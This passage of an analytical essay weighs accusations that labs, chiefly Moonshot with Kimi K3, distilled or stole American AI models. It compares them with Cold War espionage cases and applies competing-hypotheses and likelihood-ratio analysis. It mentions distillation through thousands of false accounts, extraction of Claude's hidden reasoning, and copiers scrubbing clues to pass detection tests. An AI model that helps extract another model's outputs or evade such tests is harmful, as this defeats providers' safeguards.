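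A ratio of usual compute to reported compute below about 4 should therefore not change anyone's opinion. A ratio above 12 would be a good reason to ask for the lab's token counts and chip records, though the most likely explanation would be unreported compute, followed by a method nobody else had. Only stolen weights could easily produce a ratio in the hundreds, because a thief who spent 1% of the usual compute on further training would have a ratio of 100. Comparing the two models' weight files would be a far better test for stolen weights.

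## How often have signs like these been misread?

Decades before the disputes over AI, American officials had to judge whether Soviet and Chinese weapons had appeared too early, or were too advanced, to have been developed independently. Several of those judgments have since been checked through archives, court cases and later inquiries, but most accusations about AI can't yet be checked this way.

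### The Soviet atomic bomb

Five days before the Soviet test of August 29, 1949, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, found that the agency's forecasts had become more precise but less accurate. In October 1946 its analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, but by December 1947 they doubted that the Soviets could build one before 1953. About three weeks after the test, the analysts repeated the mid-1953 estimate, according to the National Security Archive. President Truman announced the explosion three days later.

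The analysts based their timetable on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program. According to Steury, they left out the technical information that the American government had published after the war, the help of German scientists, Soviet spying, and the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. Until at least 1950, the analysts believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project.

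The analysts also discounted better evidence. An engineer at a chemical plant near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Such calcium is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium. But prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had far too little ore for that, so the analysts concluded that the Soviet program was going badly. The Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals unknown to the analysts, and they found much more uranium in East Germany. An outsider who judges a Chinese lab by a public count of its chips could make the same mistake.

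People who knew more American secrets tended to make worse forecasts. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, reports that General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. Groves had a low opinion of Soviet engineers and, unlike most forecasters, knew that his organisation controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. In 1946, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years. Gordin thinks they came closer partly by luck, because the shortages Groves expected did slow the Soviets down. Groves had not accounted for Stalin's ability to force an impoverished country to put the bomb first.

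*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) describes how Americans came to believe that the Soviets had stolen the atomic bomb rather than developed it, after Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons lab, confessed in early 1950 to spying for them. The Americans were right about the design. Yulii Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons lab, told the historian David Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had copied the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly (Atomic Heritage Foundation, *David Holloway's Interview*). Fuchs had also told them that plutonium undergoes spontaneous fission, which they could not have measured because they had no plutonium.

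But Soviet physicists had been working on the problem before any of this information reached them. In 1941 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that about ten kilograms of uranium would be enough for a bomb. The first report from a spy in London arrived that autumn, and Moscow did nothing with it for about a year.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved still differ. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs had sped up Soviet work by one to two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Holloway judged that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which implies that it saved them two or three years. In a letter quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Kurchatov wrote that the stolen information let his scientists "bypass many very labor-intensive phases".

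Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, considers the saving from espionage very hard to quantify, because the Soviets redid all the work themselves. Most of the effort in building a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium, and the Soviets had to work out the bulk of that on their own. They also had other windfalls, including a hundred tons of uranium oxide that a Soviet team found hidden in Germany. Kurchatov estimated that it brought his first reactor forward by a year.

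Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his information came from, so he presented it as his own promising ideas. They admired his intuition, and many believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem. They learned the truth only around 1990, when the history became public. Researchers at a lab accused of copying could likewise deny it in good faith and be wrong.

### The two-stage hydrogen bomb

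In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design for a hydrogen bomb. Radiation from an atomic bomb at one end of a heavy case compresses a separate package of fusion fuel at the other end, a technique called radiation implosion. The United States tested the design in November 1952. In November 1955 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that worked on the same principle. Goncharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, wrote that his country had overcome a four-year American head start.

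Many American writers concluded that the Soviets must have had help with the H-bomb. In a 2009 book, Thomas Reed, a former weapons designer, and Danny Stillman, a former head of intelligence at Los Alamos, blamed an unnamed Los Alamos scientist who had since died. According to the Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009), they relied partly on a dispute among Russian scientists over who deserved credit for the idea. That is weak evidence, because collaborators often disagree about credit.

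The evidence about Fuchs is much better. He gave the Soviets the idea of radiation implosion. In *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, De Geer (2018) recalls hearing Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, say at a 1996 conference that he had collected the documents from Fuchs in London on March 13, 1948. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* reports that Goncharov used closed Russian archives to confirm the leak. But the Soviet physicists didn't see at first how the idea could be used, and neither did Teller until 1951.

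The rest of Fuchs's information on the hydrogen bomb may have done the Soviet program more harm than good. It described an early design of Teller's that could not work. In 1948 the Soviet leadership set up two groups to study a hydrogen bomb and gave the information only to the one under Zeldovich. Soviet scientists kept working on Teller's design, which they called the "tube", until early 1954 without success. Andrei Sakharov, who was in the other group, proposed a ball with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, which became the first Soviet hydrogen bomb in August 1953. Bethe had predicted in 1952 that a program based on Fuchs's information would fail the same way the American one had.

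Sakharov's layered ball also suggests how the Soviets could have reached the two-stage design on their own. Ordinary explosives could not compress it enough. In January 1954 Zeldovich and Sakharov proposed in a memo using an atomic bomb instead, and their sketch shows what looks like the layered ball at the far end of the case. Wellerstein and Geist conclude from such documents that the Soviets did not steal the design. They add that if the security services had stolen it, they would probably have said so when Sakharov became a dissident, to discredit him.

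Shortly before the 1955 test, the heads of the Soviet project wrote to the leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had come up with the same idea, though they thought it likely. Holloway takes this as a sign that they had not stolen it. Kurchatov had hidden his sources from colleagues before, but he signed this letter and had little reason to mislead the leaders, who received the spies' reports. The case for an independent discovery is therefore strong but incomplete, and Holloway said in 2009 that it "remains unclear" exactly how the Soviet physicists arrived at the idea.

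Some of the influence may have gone the other way. Arnold Kramish, who worked on intelligence for the US Atomic Energy Commission, told De Geer that he had passed Ulam a report on Soviet experiments in compressing fusion fuel shortly before Ulam's breakthrough. Kramish believed that the report had given Ulam the idea, but there seems to be no other evidence for this.

### A copied bomber

The Soviet Tu-4 bomber was a copy of the American B-29, but the people best placed to recognise this at first refused to believe it. The Soviets had kept three B-29s that landed on their territory in 1944. According to CBS News, engineers took one apart, used another for test flights and left the third untouched as a model.

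In November 1946 a German newspaper reported that the Soviets were building a copy of the B-29. Most aviation experts rejected the story because they did not think Soviet industry was advanced enough, according to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*. Yet that same year the Soviet government had tried to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brakes. On August 3, 1947, Western observers at an air show near Moscow saw three large bombers fly past and assumed they were the three captured aircraft. Then a fourth appeared, and the Warfare History Network reports that the observers realised the Soviets had made their own. The fourth bomber was excellent evidence because the Soviets could only have got it by building it.

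Even with three B-29s to work from, the Soviet Union needed 900 factories and research facilities and 105,000 drawings to copy the bomber. It spent more on the copy than on any earlier aircraft project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). Similarly, a lab that stole only a training recipe would still have to make the method work.

### China and the W-88 warhead

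In 1992 American intelligence agencies learned from a series of Chinese nuclear tests that China was working on smaller and lighter thermonuclear warheads. Officials did not think Chinese science was advanced enough for this and suspected theft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* (1999). They underrated a country that had tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1967, less than three years after its first atomic bomb. China also had its own reason to want small warheads, which it needed for mobile missiles that could survive an attack.

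In 1995 the suspicion gained support when an informant gave the CIA a secret Chinese document containing details of the W-88, the warhead on America's Trident submarine missiles. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant. The document proved that China had classified information about the W-88, but it did not show who had leaked the information or whether China had used it to design the warheads it had tested.

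In May 1999 a House committee led by the Republican Christopher Cox published a much broader accusation. Its chapter on warheads, available as RRojas Databank's *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, states that China had stolen information on seven American thermonuclear warheads and that this had helped it build and test its own modern weapons. The committee said China collected information through espionage, but also by reading unclassified publications and meeting with American scientists.

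The intelligence agencies had completed their own damage assessment in April. They agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage and judged that it had "probably accelerated" the development of future Chinese weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2000). In *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*, published by the Arms Control Association, the agencies were more cautious than the committee. They thought China was more likely to have used the information to guide its own program than to replicate American warheads. They attributed China's progress to espionage, published material, contacts with foreign scientists and its own work, and wrote that nobody could determine how much each had contributed.

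President Clinton said that month that China had "only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat in the last 15 years". He was defending his policy of engagement with China, but he was talking about weapons in service, while the committee was mostly concerned with designs and tests. In June the Carnegie Endowment (1999) complained that the damage assessment, which an outside panel of experts had reviewed, had been overlooked in the political uproar. In December scholars at Stanford University, including the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, published a critique of the Cox Report, finding that some of its important facts were wrong and a number of its conclusions unwarranted.

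Investigators looked for the source of the leak mainly at Los Alamos and settled on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the lab. The lab dismissed him in March 1999, and in December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling secret information. He had copied weapons files onto portable tapes, but prosecutors never charged him with giving W-88 details to China, and nobody has stood trial for that leak. In September 2000, after nine months in solitary confinement, he pleaded guilty to one count. The government dropped the other 58, and the judge apologised to him. Many people at other agencies and contractors had also had access to the W-88 details, and critics called the investigation too narrow.

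The accusation that China had obtained American secrets survived, but the case against the man officials blamed mostly collapsed. How much the secrets had contributed was never settled.

### How skill and theft went together

The Soviet Union and China both had strong scientists of their own and also took secrets. The two are compatible, because a country needs skill to use what it steals. According to Holloway, the Soviets could exploit information from Britain and America because their own nuclear physics was already so advanced. A country without physicists as able as Khariton might have learned very little from a sketch of the plutonium bomb.

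Good published research is therefore only weak evidence that a lab took nothing. It is more useful for judging how much of the result was the lab's own work, because a skilled lab would have achieved more without help. Moonshot's publications, for example, help in estimating how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Moonshot's own work, but they are hardly evidence of whether Moonshot also distilled Claude.

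### How the AI accusations turned out

The table lists twelve accusations from the disputes over AI and the sign that prompted each one. For unsettled accusations, the last column gives the evidence that could settle them.

| Claim | Sign | Outcome | What settled it, or could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding stole Google's files to benefit China | Copied files | Theft confirmed, espionage rejected | Jury's verdict and judge's ruling, with an appeal pending |
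| xAI trained on OpenAI's outputs | Grok cited OpenAI's policy | Partly confirmed | Musk's answer in court |
| Llama 3-V's makers copied MiniCPM | Same tokenizer and misread characters | Confirmed | Tests of both models, then an apology |
| Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi | References to Kimi, same tokenizer | Confirmed, with Moonshot's permission | Statements by both companies |
| Upstage built Solar on GLM | Similar normalisation weights | Refuted | Better comparison of public weights |
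| Huawei built Pangu on Qwen | Similar variation across layers | Unresolved | Unit-by-unit comparison of public weights |
| DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs | Account activity, writing style | Unresolved | DeepSeek's training data |
| Anthropic distilled Qwen | Claude called itself Qwen | Unresolved, probably false | Anthropic's training data |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled Claude | Account records | Unresolved | Outside audit of the logs, the labs' training data |
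| Moonshot distilled Fable 5 for K3 | Officials' statements, wrong name, timing | Unresolved | Weights saved before June 9, account records |
| Moonshot passed Claude's answers off as Kimi's | Account records | Unresolved | Outside audit of the logs |
| Chinese models carry American watermarks | Treasury secretary's statement | Unresolved | A test with the provider's secret key |

Only five of the twelve accusations have been resolved, and one of those five was false. The share of false accusations among all twelve could be as low as 8% (one in twelve) if the seven unresolved ones are true, or as high as 67% (eight in twelve) if they are false, so the one-in-five rate among resolved cases may not hold for such accusations in general.

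Even a complete table would not give a general error rate, because nobody chose these cases at random. People accuse labs that have just done surprisingly well, and journalists report the accusations that sound most dramatic. More than a hundred models in the mid-2026 survey gave a wrong name at least once, but only a handful led to a public accusation.

Whether an accusation gets settled also depends on who cooperates. Observers could clear Upstage within days because the weights of both models were public and the company showed its training records. To clear itself, a lab accused of distillation would have to open its training data, which it may want to keep secret even if it is innocent. Some false accusations will therefore stay unresolved indefinitely, as will some true ones, because most confirmations depended on an admission, and it is easier to admit copying a model that was free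 to download.

The table also leaves out thefts that nobody has noticed. According to Wellerstein, General Groves's security officers tapped telephones and read mail at Los Alamos but did not catch any spies there during the war. At least three spies were working there. One of them, Ted Hall, never faced charges, and the public learned about him only two years before his death. A list of known thefts from Los Alamos drawn up in the summer of 1949 would have been empty. Tests can also fail to detect that one AI model was trained on another's outputs, as Copyleaks's did with Microsoft's Phi-4.

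### Errors that recur

Observers often forget how much a rival can learn without stealing anything. The CIA's analysts made no allowance for the American government's 1945 official account of the Manhattan Project. People who took DeepSeek's quick development of R1 as proof of theft similarly overlooked what the company could have learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1.

Observers also assume that access to an idea means the idea contributed to the result. The idea of radiation implosion reached Moscow in 1948, but the Soviets did not use it in a working design until 1954 at the earliest. The American agencies made the same assumption in their advisory on distillation. The CIA's analysts made the opposite error when they assumed that Soviet spies had achieved nothing.

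Underrating a rival can lead to a false accusation or a missed theft. Officials who thought little of Chinese science saw China's new warheads as a sign of espionage, while experts dismissed a true report that the Soviets were copying the B-29 because they had a low opinion of Soviet industry. Gordin found that people who said in 1945 that the Soviets were five years from a bomb were still saying "five years" in 1947 and 1949. When forecasters have repeatedly underestimated a rival, their surprise at its next success is weak evidence of theft, because an independent success would have surprised them just as much. Analysts who had not expected a model as strong as Kimi K3 until 2027 should check how accurate their earlier forecasts about Chinese labs were.

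Many of the people making these judgments had something to gain. Gordin reports that the US Air Force, which would deliver nuclear weapons, forecast an early Soviet bomb, while the Navy, which perhaps feared becoming obsolete, forecast a late one. Each could find data to support its view. People can even have an interest in exaggerating their own side's thefts. In Russia in the 1990s, veterans of the intelligence services and the nuclear scientists argued bitterly over who deserved credit for the Soviet bomb.

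An accuser with a stake in the outcome may still be partly right. Teller wanted a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and Fuchs's confession helped him argue for it. In 1952 he warned that Fuchs might have given the Soviets radiation implosion, which Fuchs denied to the FBI. Teller was right about the leak, but he seems to have greatly overestimated how much it would help the Soviets.

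## How should the signs be weighed together?

In the 1940s, CIA analysts discounted a report of unusual calcium shipments because they believed the Soviet bomb was years away. Intelligence agencies' standard method for countering this habit is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed for CIA analysts working on especially difficult problems. Statisticians would instead multiply likelihood ratios. Both methods can be applied to Kimi K3, but both fail if the analyst counts one sign twice or trusts a faked one.

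### Heuer's method

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), describes how analysts typically pick the explanation that seems most likely and check whether the evidence fits it. It usually does, because most evidence fits several explanations.

In Heuer's method, the analyst instead begins by listing every reasonable explanation, preferably with colleagues of different backgrounds. The analyst then lists the evidence, including assumptions and things that should have happened but did not, and draws a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Row by row, the analyst marks whether each item fits or contradicts each explanation, and removes items that fit all of them equally well because they don't help distinguish between them. Heuer compares such items to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill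 but not which illness it is. In his worked example, about whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993, Saddam Hussein's public statement is not useful evidence because he might have said the same thing whether or not he planned to retaliate.

The analyst then reads down the columns, looking for reasons to reject each explanation. The best explanation is usually the one with the least evidence against it. The analyst also checks whether the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong, reports the less likely explanations, and writes down in advance what would change the judgment.

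Heuer distinguishes a disproved explanation, which evidence contradicts, from an unproven one, which merely lacks support. He wants analysts to keep the unproven ones in the table.

### Does the method improve judgment?

American law has required the intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this kind since 2004, but researchers have rarely tested them on working analysts. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half, chosen at random, had half a day of ACH training and were told to use the method, while the others could work however they liked.

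Each analyst had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The file gave each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, such as his languages and clothing, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The correct answer could therefore be calculated. The man had a 46% chance of being a Conda and a 31% chance of being a Dengo.

Nine of the 25 ACH analysts (36%) chose Conda, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%). Guessing would have produced 25%. Only five ACH analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each tribe. ACH gives no guidance on base rates, and only three ACH analysts used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 in the other group. Those shares mattered because, on the 12 facts alone, the man best matched the Acanda, who made up only 5% of the population.

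Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, analysed the same analysts' probabilities. Each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average and the other group's by 21, a gap that could be due to chance. Random numbers would have been off by 33 points.

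ACH training did make analysts much better at recognising which facts were useful (a correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, against 0.17), but this did not make their answers more accurate. Part of the reason may be ACH's rule of ignoring supporting evidence. Mandel and colleagues give the example of an explanation that four pieces of evidence strongly support and one strongly contradicts. ACH ranks it below an explanation that one piece weakly supports, one weakly contradicts and three don't affect.

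Two simple corrections worked better. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, so that 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error by 35%. Averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted answers brought the total reduction to 61%, and groups of two or three were enough for most of the additional gain. Averaging reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount, so the smaller error alone is not a sign of collective wisdom. But averaging also improved the ranking of the tribes for the analysts' answers and not for random numbers.

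Experiments as a whole show little or no overall benefit from ACH, although parts of the method may help. Some reviewers have been more favourable. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) pointed to a 2000 paper by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, who found that ACH had significant advantages over less formal approaches. A 2017 review by Stephen Coulthart called ACH effective and its evidence base "highly credible". Mandel and colleagues reply that the earlier studies were small or poorly controlled and that their results were mixed. In one with 24 participants, ACH reduced the tendency to favour an initial guess among people with no experience of analysis, but not among experienced analysts. Researchers have since tried ACH on other groups. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues asked 191 law students to investigate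 a criminal case.

A defender of ACH could also object that the tribe task is unlike real intelligence work. Dhami and colleagues answer that ACH should do better on a tidy problem than on a messy one. Their answer is only partly convincing. The task supplied all four explanations and stated that the man had taken a truth serum, so it could not test whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they had missed or suspect a deception, which is partly what Heuer designed it for. Heuer also promised only better odds of a right answer and a record that others could check. The evidence supports using his table to organise a dispute, but not using his scoring rule to decide it.

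### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Heuer mentions an optional refinement, in which the analyst fills each cell with the probability of seeing that item if the explanation is true. Dividing one cell by another in the same row gives a likelihood ratio, and the odds rule extends to any number of signs:

odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

In the tribe task, the Conda are 30% of the population and the Dengo 45%, so the odds of Conda to Dengo start at 2:3. The man speaks Zimban, as do 75% of the Conda and 25% of the Dengo, which gives a ratio of 3. He has no political affiliation, which is true of 25% of the Conda and 75% of the Dengo, so that ratio is 1/3 and cancels the first. Four of the 12 facts are equally common in both tribes and don't change the odds. All 12 ratios multiply to 2.25, so the final odds are 2/3 × 2.25 = 1.5, which matches the correct answer of 46% to 31%.

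This multiplication assumes that the facts are independent within each tribe, as Mandel and colleagues acknowledge. Signs of copying often are not, because they have a common cause. The correct rule for two signs is

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × LR(B, given A)

Suppose that models trained on Claude's text are three times as likely as other models to have a Claude-like style, and also three times as likely to call themselves Claude. Multiplying the two ratios gives 9. But the OLMo experiment found that a model that learns Claude's style tends to take on the name too. If, among models with the style, 70% of those trained on Claude's text use the name and 50% of the others do, the name contributes a ratio of only 1.4, and the combined ratio is 4.2.

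Accusations from different organizations can have a common cause too, because Anthropic shares its technical indicators with other labs and the government. Lists can also make evidence look more plentiful than it is. The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI names 18 models that Moonshot allegedly distilled, but "Nano Banana" and "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" are the same Google model, and GPT-oss-20b is an open-weight model that anyone may download and distil.

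### Kimi K3 in Heuer's table

There are four main explanations for K3's quality: stolen weights or secrets, distillation of Claude, Moonshot's own lawful work, and computing power the public did not know about. ACH assumes only one explanation is right, but these can all be true together. The table therefore treats whether each one played a substantial part as a separate question. Stolen weights and stolen secrets need separate columns because they leave different traces.

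| Evidence | Stolen weights | Stolen secrets | Distillation | Lawful own work | Undeclared compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's records of Moonshot extracting Claude's reasoning | Against | Neutral | Fits | Neutral | Neutral |
| K3 sometimes called itself Claude | Fits | Neutral | Fits | Neutral | Neutral |
| Moonshot had already published K3's main design changes | Against | Neutral | Neutral | Fits | Neutral |
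| K3 was on the trend line for Chinese models | Against | Neutral | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| K3's weights are public, but no American lab has reported a match | Against | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Moonshot reportedly had a channel for restricted chips | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Fits |

The account records count against stolen weights because a lab with the weights could read Claude's reasoning directly and would not need thousands of false accounts. The table leaves out China's denials because, like Saddam's statement, they fit every column. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) is one report of these denials.

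Four signs count against the explanation that the weights were stolen, and none count against the others. Heuer's method, which compares explanations by the evidence against them, therefore rejects stolen weights but cannot rank the rest. It treats distillation, which three signs support, the same as stolen secrets, which none support. Stolen secrets remain unproven, but hardly any public evidence could disprove that explanation, because a stolen method leaves almost no trace in a model.

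### Kimi K3 in likelihood ratios

Likelihood ratios can account for the supporting evidence that Heuer's rule ignores, but someone has to choose the numbers. The ranges in the next table are illustrative judgments, not measurements. The table gives separate ranges for the claims of access, use and contribution, and for whether Moonshot used Fable 5 or only older Claude models.

| Claim | Signs and their ratios | Combined ratio |
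|---|---|---|
| Access: Moonshot secretly obtained a large amount of Claude's output | Anthropic's account records (10 to 50), OpenAI's attribution (1 to 2) | 10 to 100 |
| Use: Moonshot trained K3 on some of that output | Extraction of hidden reasoning (2 to 8), K3's name and style (1.5 to 4) | 3 to 32 |
| Fable: the output it used included answers from Fable 5 | Officials' statements (2 to 5), Anthropic's emphasis on Opus (0.3 to 0.7) | 0.6 to 3.5 |
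| Contribution: Claude's output supplied at least a quarter of K3's improvement over K2 | Amount of data (1 to 4), position on the trend line (0.5 to 1), Moonshot's published methods (0.5 to 1) | 0.25 to 4 |
| Compute: Moonshot had far more computing power than was publicly known | Reports about its chips (3 to 10), strong performance (1 to 2) | 3 to 20 |

For access, suppose there was a 50% chance that Anthropic would publish such a detailed accusation if it were true. If it were false, the chance might be 1% to 5%, mainly because Anthropic could have confused Moonshot with another customer of the same proxy service. The accusation would then be 10 to 50 times as likely if true as if false. OpenAI's attribution adds little and the advisory adds nothing, because the companies share indicators.

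The best evidence of use is that Moonshot allegedly extracted Claude's hidden reasoning, with a trick much like the one OpenAI reported. A company that only wanted to answer its customers, or to have Claude write software, would not need to do this. But Anthropic can see only the requests, so it inferred what Moonshot did with the results. The name K3 gave itself and its style count together as one sign, with a low ratio because K3 soon stopped calling itself Claude.

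Anthropic also now says its own research found that distillation can produce significant gains in coding, reasoning and similar skills from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected. This is relevant to how much distillation contributed, but Anthropic published no figures with the statement and did not test Moonshot's training process. The published methods and the trend line are modest evidence against a large contribution.

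The next table shows how likely three readers would find each claim after weighing the signs, if they started at 20%, 50% and 80%. Each cell's range comes from the lowest and highest combined ratios. The figures for use assume access, and those for Fable and contribution assume use.

| Claim | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 71–96% | 91–99% | 98% or more |
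| Use | 43–89% | 75–97% | 92–99% |
| Fable | 13–47% | 38–78% | 71–93% |
| Contribution | 6–50% | 20–80% | 50–94% |
| Compute | 43–83% | 75–95% | 92–99% |

Readers should think access likely from any of these starting points, even if they are doubters who accept only the lowest ratios. The conclusion about use holds up nearly as well. The answers on Fable and contribution depend mostly on what the reader believed beforehand, so a confident public statement about either reflects a prior opinion or unpublished evidence.

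The compute figures concern only whether Moonshot had the chips, not how many it used for K3. The compute and distillation figures need not add up to 100%, because proof that Moonshot had smuggled chips would not be proof that it had not distilled Claude. Only the shares that compute and distillation each contributed to K3's quality must add up to 100%.

The White House's accusation combines several claims, so its probability is lower than that of any one of them. For a reader who starts at 50% on each claim, the probability that Moonshot secretly obtained Claude's output, trained K3 on it and owed it at least a quarter of K3's improvement is between

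0.91 × 0.75 × 0.20 = 14% and 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.80 = 77%

The starting probability for stolen weights should be much lower, because nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft from a leading lab. Moonshot's different design and the lack of a reported match count as one sign, since a model with a different design would not match anyway. If that sign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 to 0.4, even someone who began at 10% should end between 1% and 4%. This estimate applies only to a K3 built directly on Claude's weights, not to a new model trained on the output probabilities of a stolen copy of Claude.

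The evidence is about as likely if Moonshot stole secrets as if it didn't, so it gives readers little reason to change their opinion on that question. Moonshot's own lawful work almost certainly contributed to K3, given the company's publications and the likely timing of the model's pre-training.

Readers who disagree with these ratios can substitute their own. The tribe experiment suggests asking two or three people to fill in the table separately and averaging their answers.

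### Probability and confidence

A 50% probability can reflect strong evidence or a lack of it. Someone who has examined a fair coin gives heads a 50% chance, but someone who gives a 50% chance that Claude contributed heavily to K3 may have no good evidence either way. American intelligence agencies distinguish between these cases under Intelligence Community Directive 203, their standard for written analysis.

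The directive defines words for probability. "Roughly even chance" means 45% to 55%, "likely" 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. Confidence is a separate judgment about the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind an assessment, so an analyst can have high confidence that an event is unlikely. To prevent confusion, the directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

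Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular labs "with high confidence", but that phrase describes its own evidence, which outsiders have not seen, and does not give the chance that it is wrong. Using the directive's terms, an outsider could say with moderate confidence that Moonshot very likely had secret access to Claude, because the logs are private but the account of them is detailed and several findings agree. For how much that access contributed, the outsider should give a range as wide as the one in the table and state low confidence.

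### Planted and missing clues

Heuer tells analysts to ask whether someone could have manipulated the evidence their conclusion depends on. The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang shows how convincing a false clue can be. During the opening ceremony on February 9, malware later named Olympic Destroyer wiped computers belonging to the organisers and took down their website and wireless network. Some spectators could not print their tickets.

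Researchers soon found similarities to the work of several hacker groups. The most impressive was in the program's "Rich header", a little-known record that Microsoft's tools leave in a Windows program, showing which versions of the tools built it. The header exactly matched one from an earlier program by Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. Such matches are rare enough that researchers treat them almost as fingerprints.

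Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header listed development tools from the 1990s, but the program relied on components those tools could not have used. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. In October 2020 the United States charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, with this attack and others. Britain said the GRU had disguised itself as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

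A match like the Rich header's might occur by chance less than once in a million programs, which suggests a likelihood ratio of a million. But the sign also appears whenever somebody forges it. If f is the probability of a forgery when the suspect is innocent, the ratio cannot exceed

1 / f

A 2% chance of forgery therefore limits the ratio to 50, however rare the coincidence. This is a further reason not to put the ratio for Anthropic's account records above 50. Someone could have forged the metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but this is unlikely because the forger would have had to imitate the company through millions of costly exchanges. Kaspersky exposed the Olympic forgery by comparing an easily faked detail with one that was hard to fake. An examiner of Anthropic's logs could similarly compare the names in the metadata with payments, or with Moonshot's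 unpublished plans.

Removing clues is easier than planting them, so a missing clue can be weak evidence of independence. Suppose that a test detects 85% of copies and wrongly flags 5% of independent models. The likelihood ratio for passing, comparing copies with independent models, is 0.15/0.95, or 0.16, which is good evidence of independence. If four in five copiers clean their data well enough to pass, the test detects only 17% of copies. The ratio rises to 0.83/0.95, or 0.87, and passing is almost no evidence at all. Heuer makes the same point about India's nuclear tests in 1998. American agencies had reported no sign that India would test soon, but they should have asked whether they could expect to see any sign if India was hiding its preparations. K3's later answers, in which it no longer called itself Claude, are similarly weak evidence, because a copier could have removed that clue.

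### Which evidence would change the result most

The most useful evidence would be about contribution and the role of Fable, the claims with the widest ranges. More account records like those already published would mostly confirm access, which is already likely.

| Evidence | Who could supply it | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Account logs, shown to a neutral examiner | Anthropic | Access, and how much came from Fable |
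| Customers' own copies of their requests to Kimi | Moonshot's customers | Whether Moonshot passed requests to Claude |
| The key to a secret watermark, deposited before K3's release | Anthropic, if it planted one | Use |
| Training logs and a list of the training data | Moonshot | Use, including Fable |
| Dated checkpoints | Moonshot, or a company that stored them | Contribution |
| Chip and cluster records | Moonshot, Alibaba, data centres in Thailand | Compute |

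Moonshot's customers could test, without Moonshot's help, Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot secretly relayed their requests to Claude. Anthropic says these requests included internal code and live passwords that an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company had typed into Kimi. A customer who kept such a request could give it to an examiner, who would look for the same text in Anthropic's logs. If the text reached Claude within seconds of being typed into Kimi, Moonshot or a contractor handling its traffic almost certainly sent it. A transcript bought later from a reseller would not match that timing. The customers may not want to come forward, since some of them apparently work for the Chinese state or its military.

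An examiner who saw Anthropic's logs could publish the number of exchanges with each Claude model. A count of zero for Fable would nearly refute the White House's claim, unless the traffic had gone through a cloud platform or another company. Millions of exchanges with Fable would make the claim much more credible, especially if most came before July.

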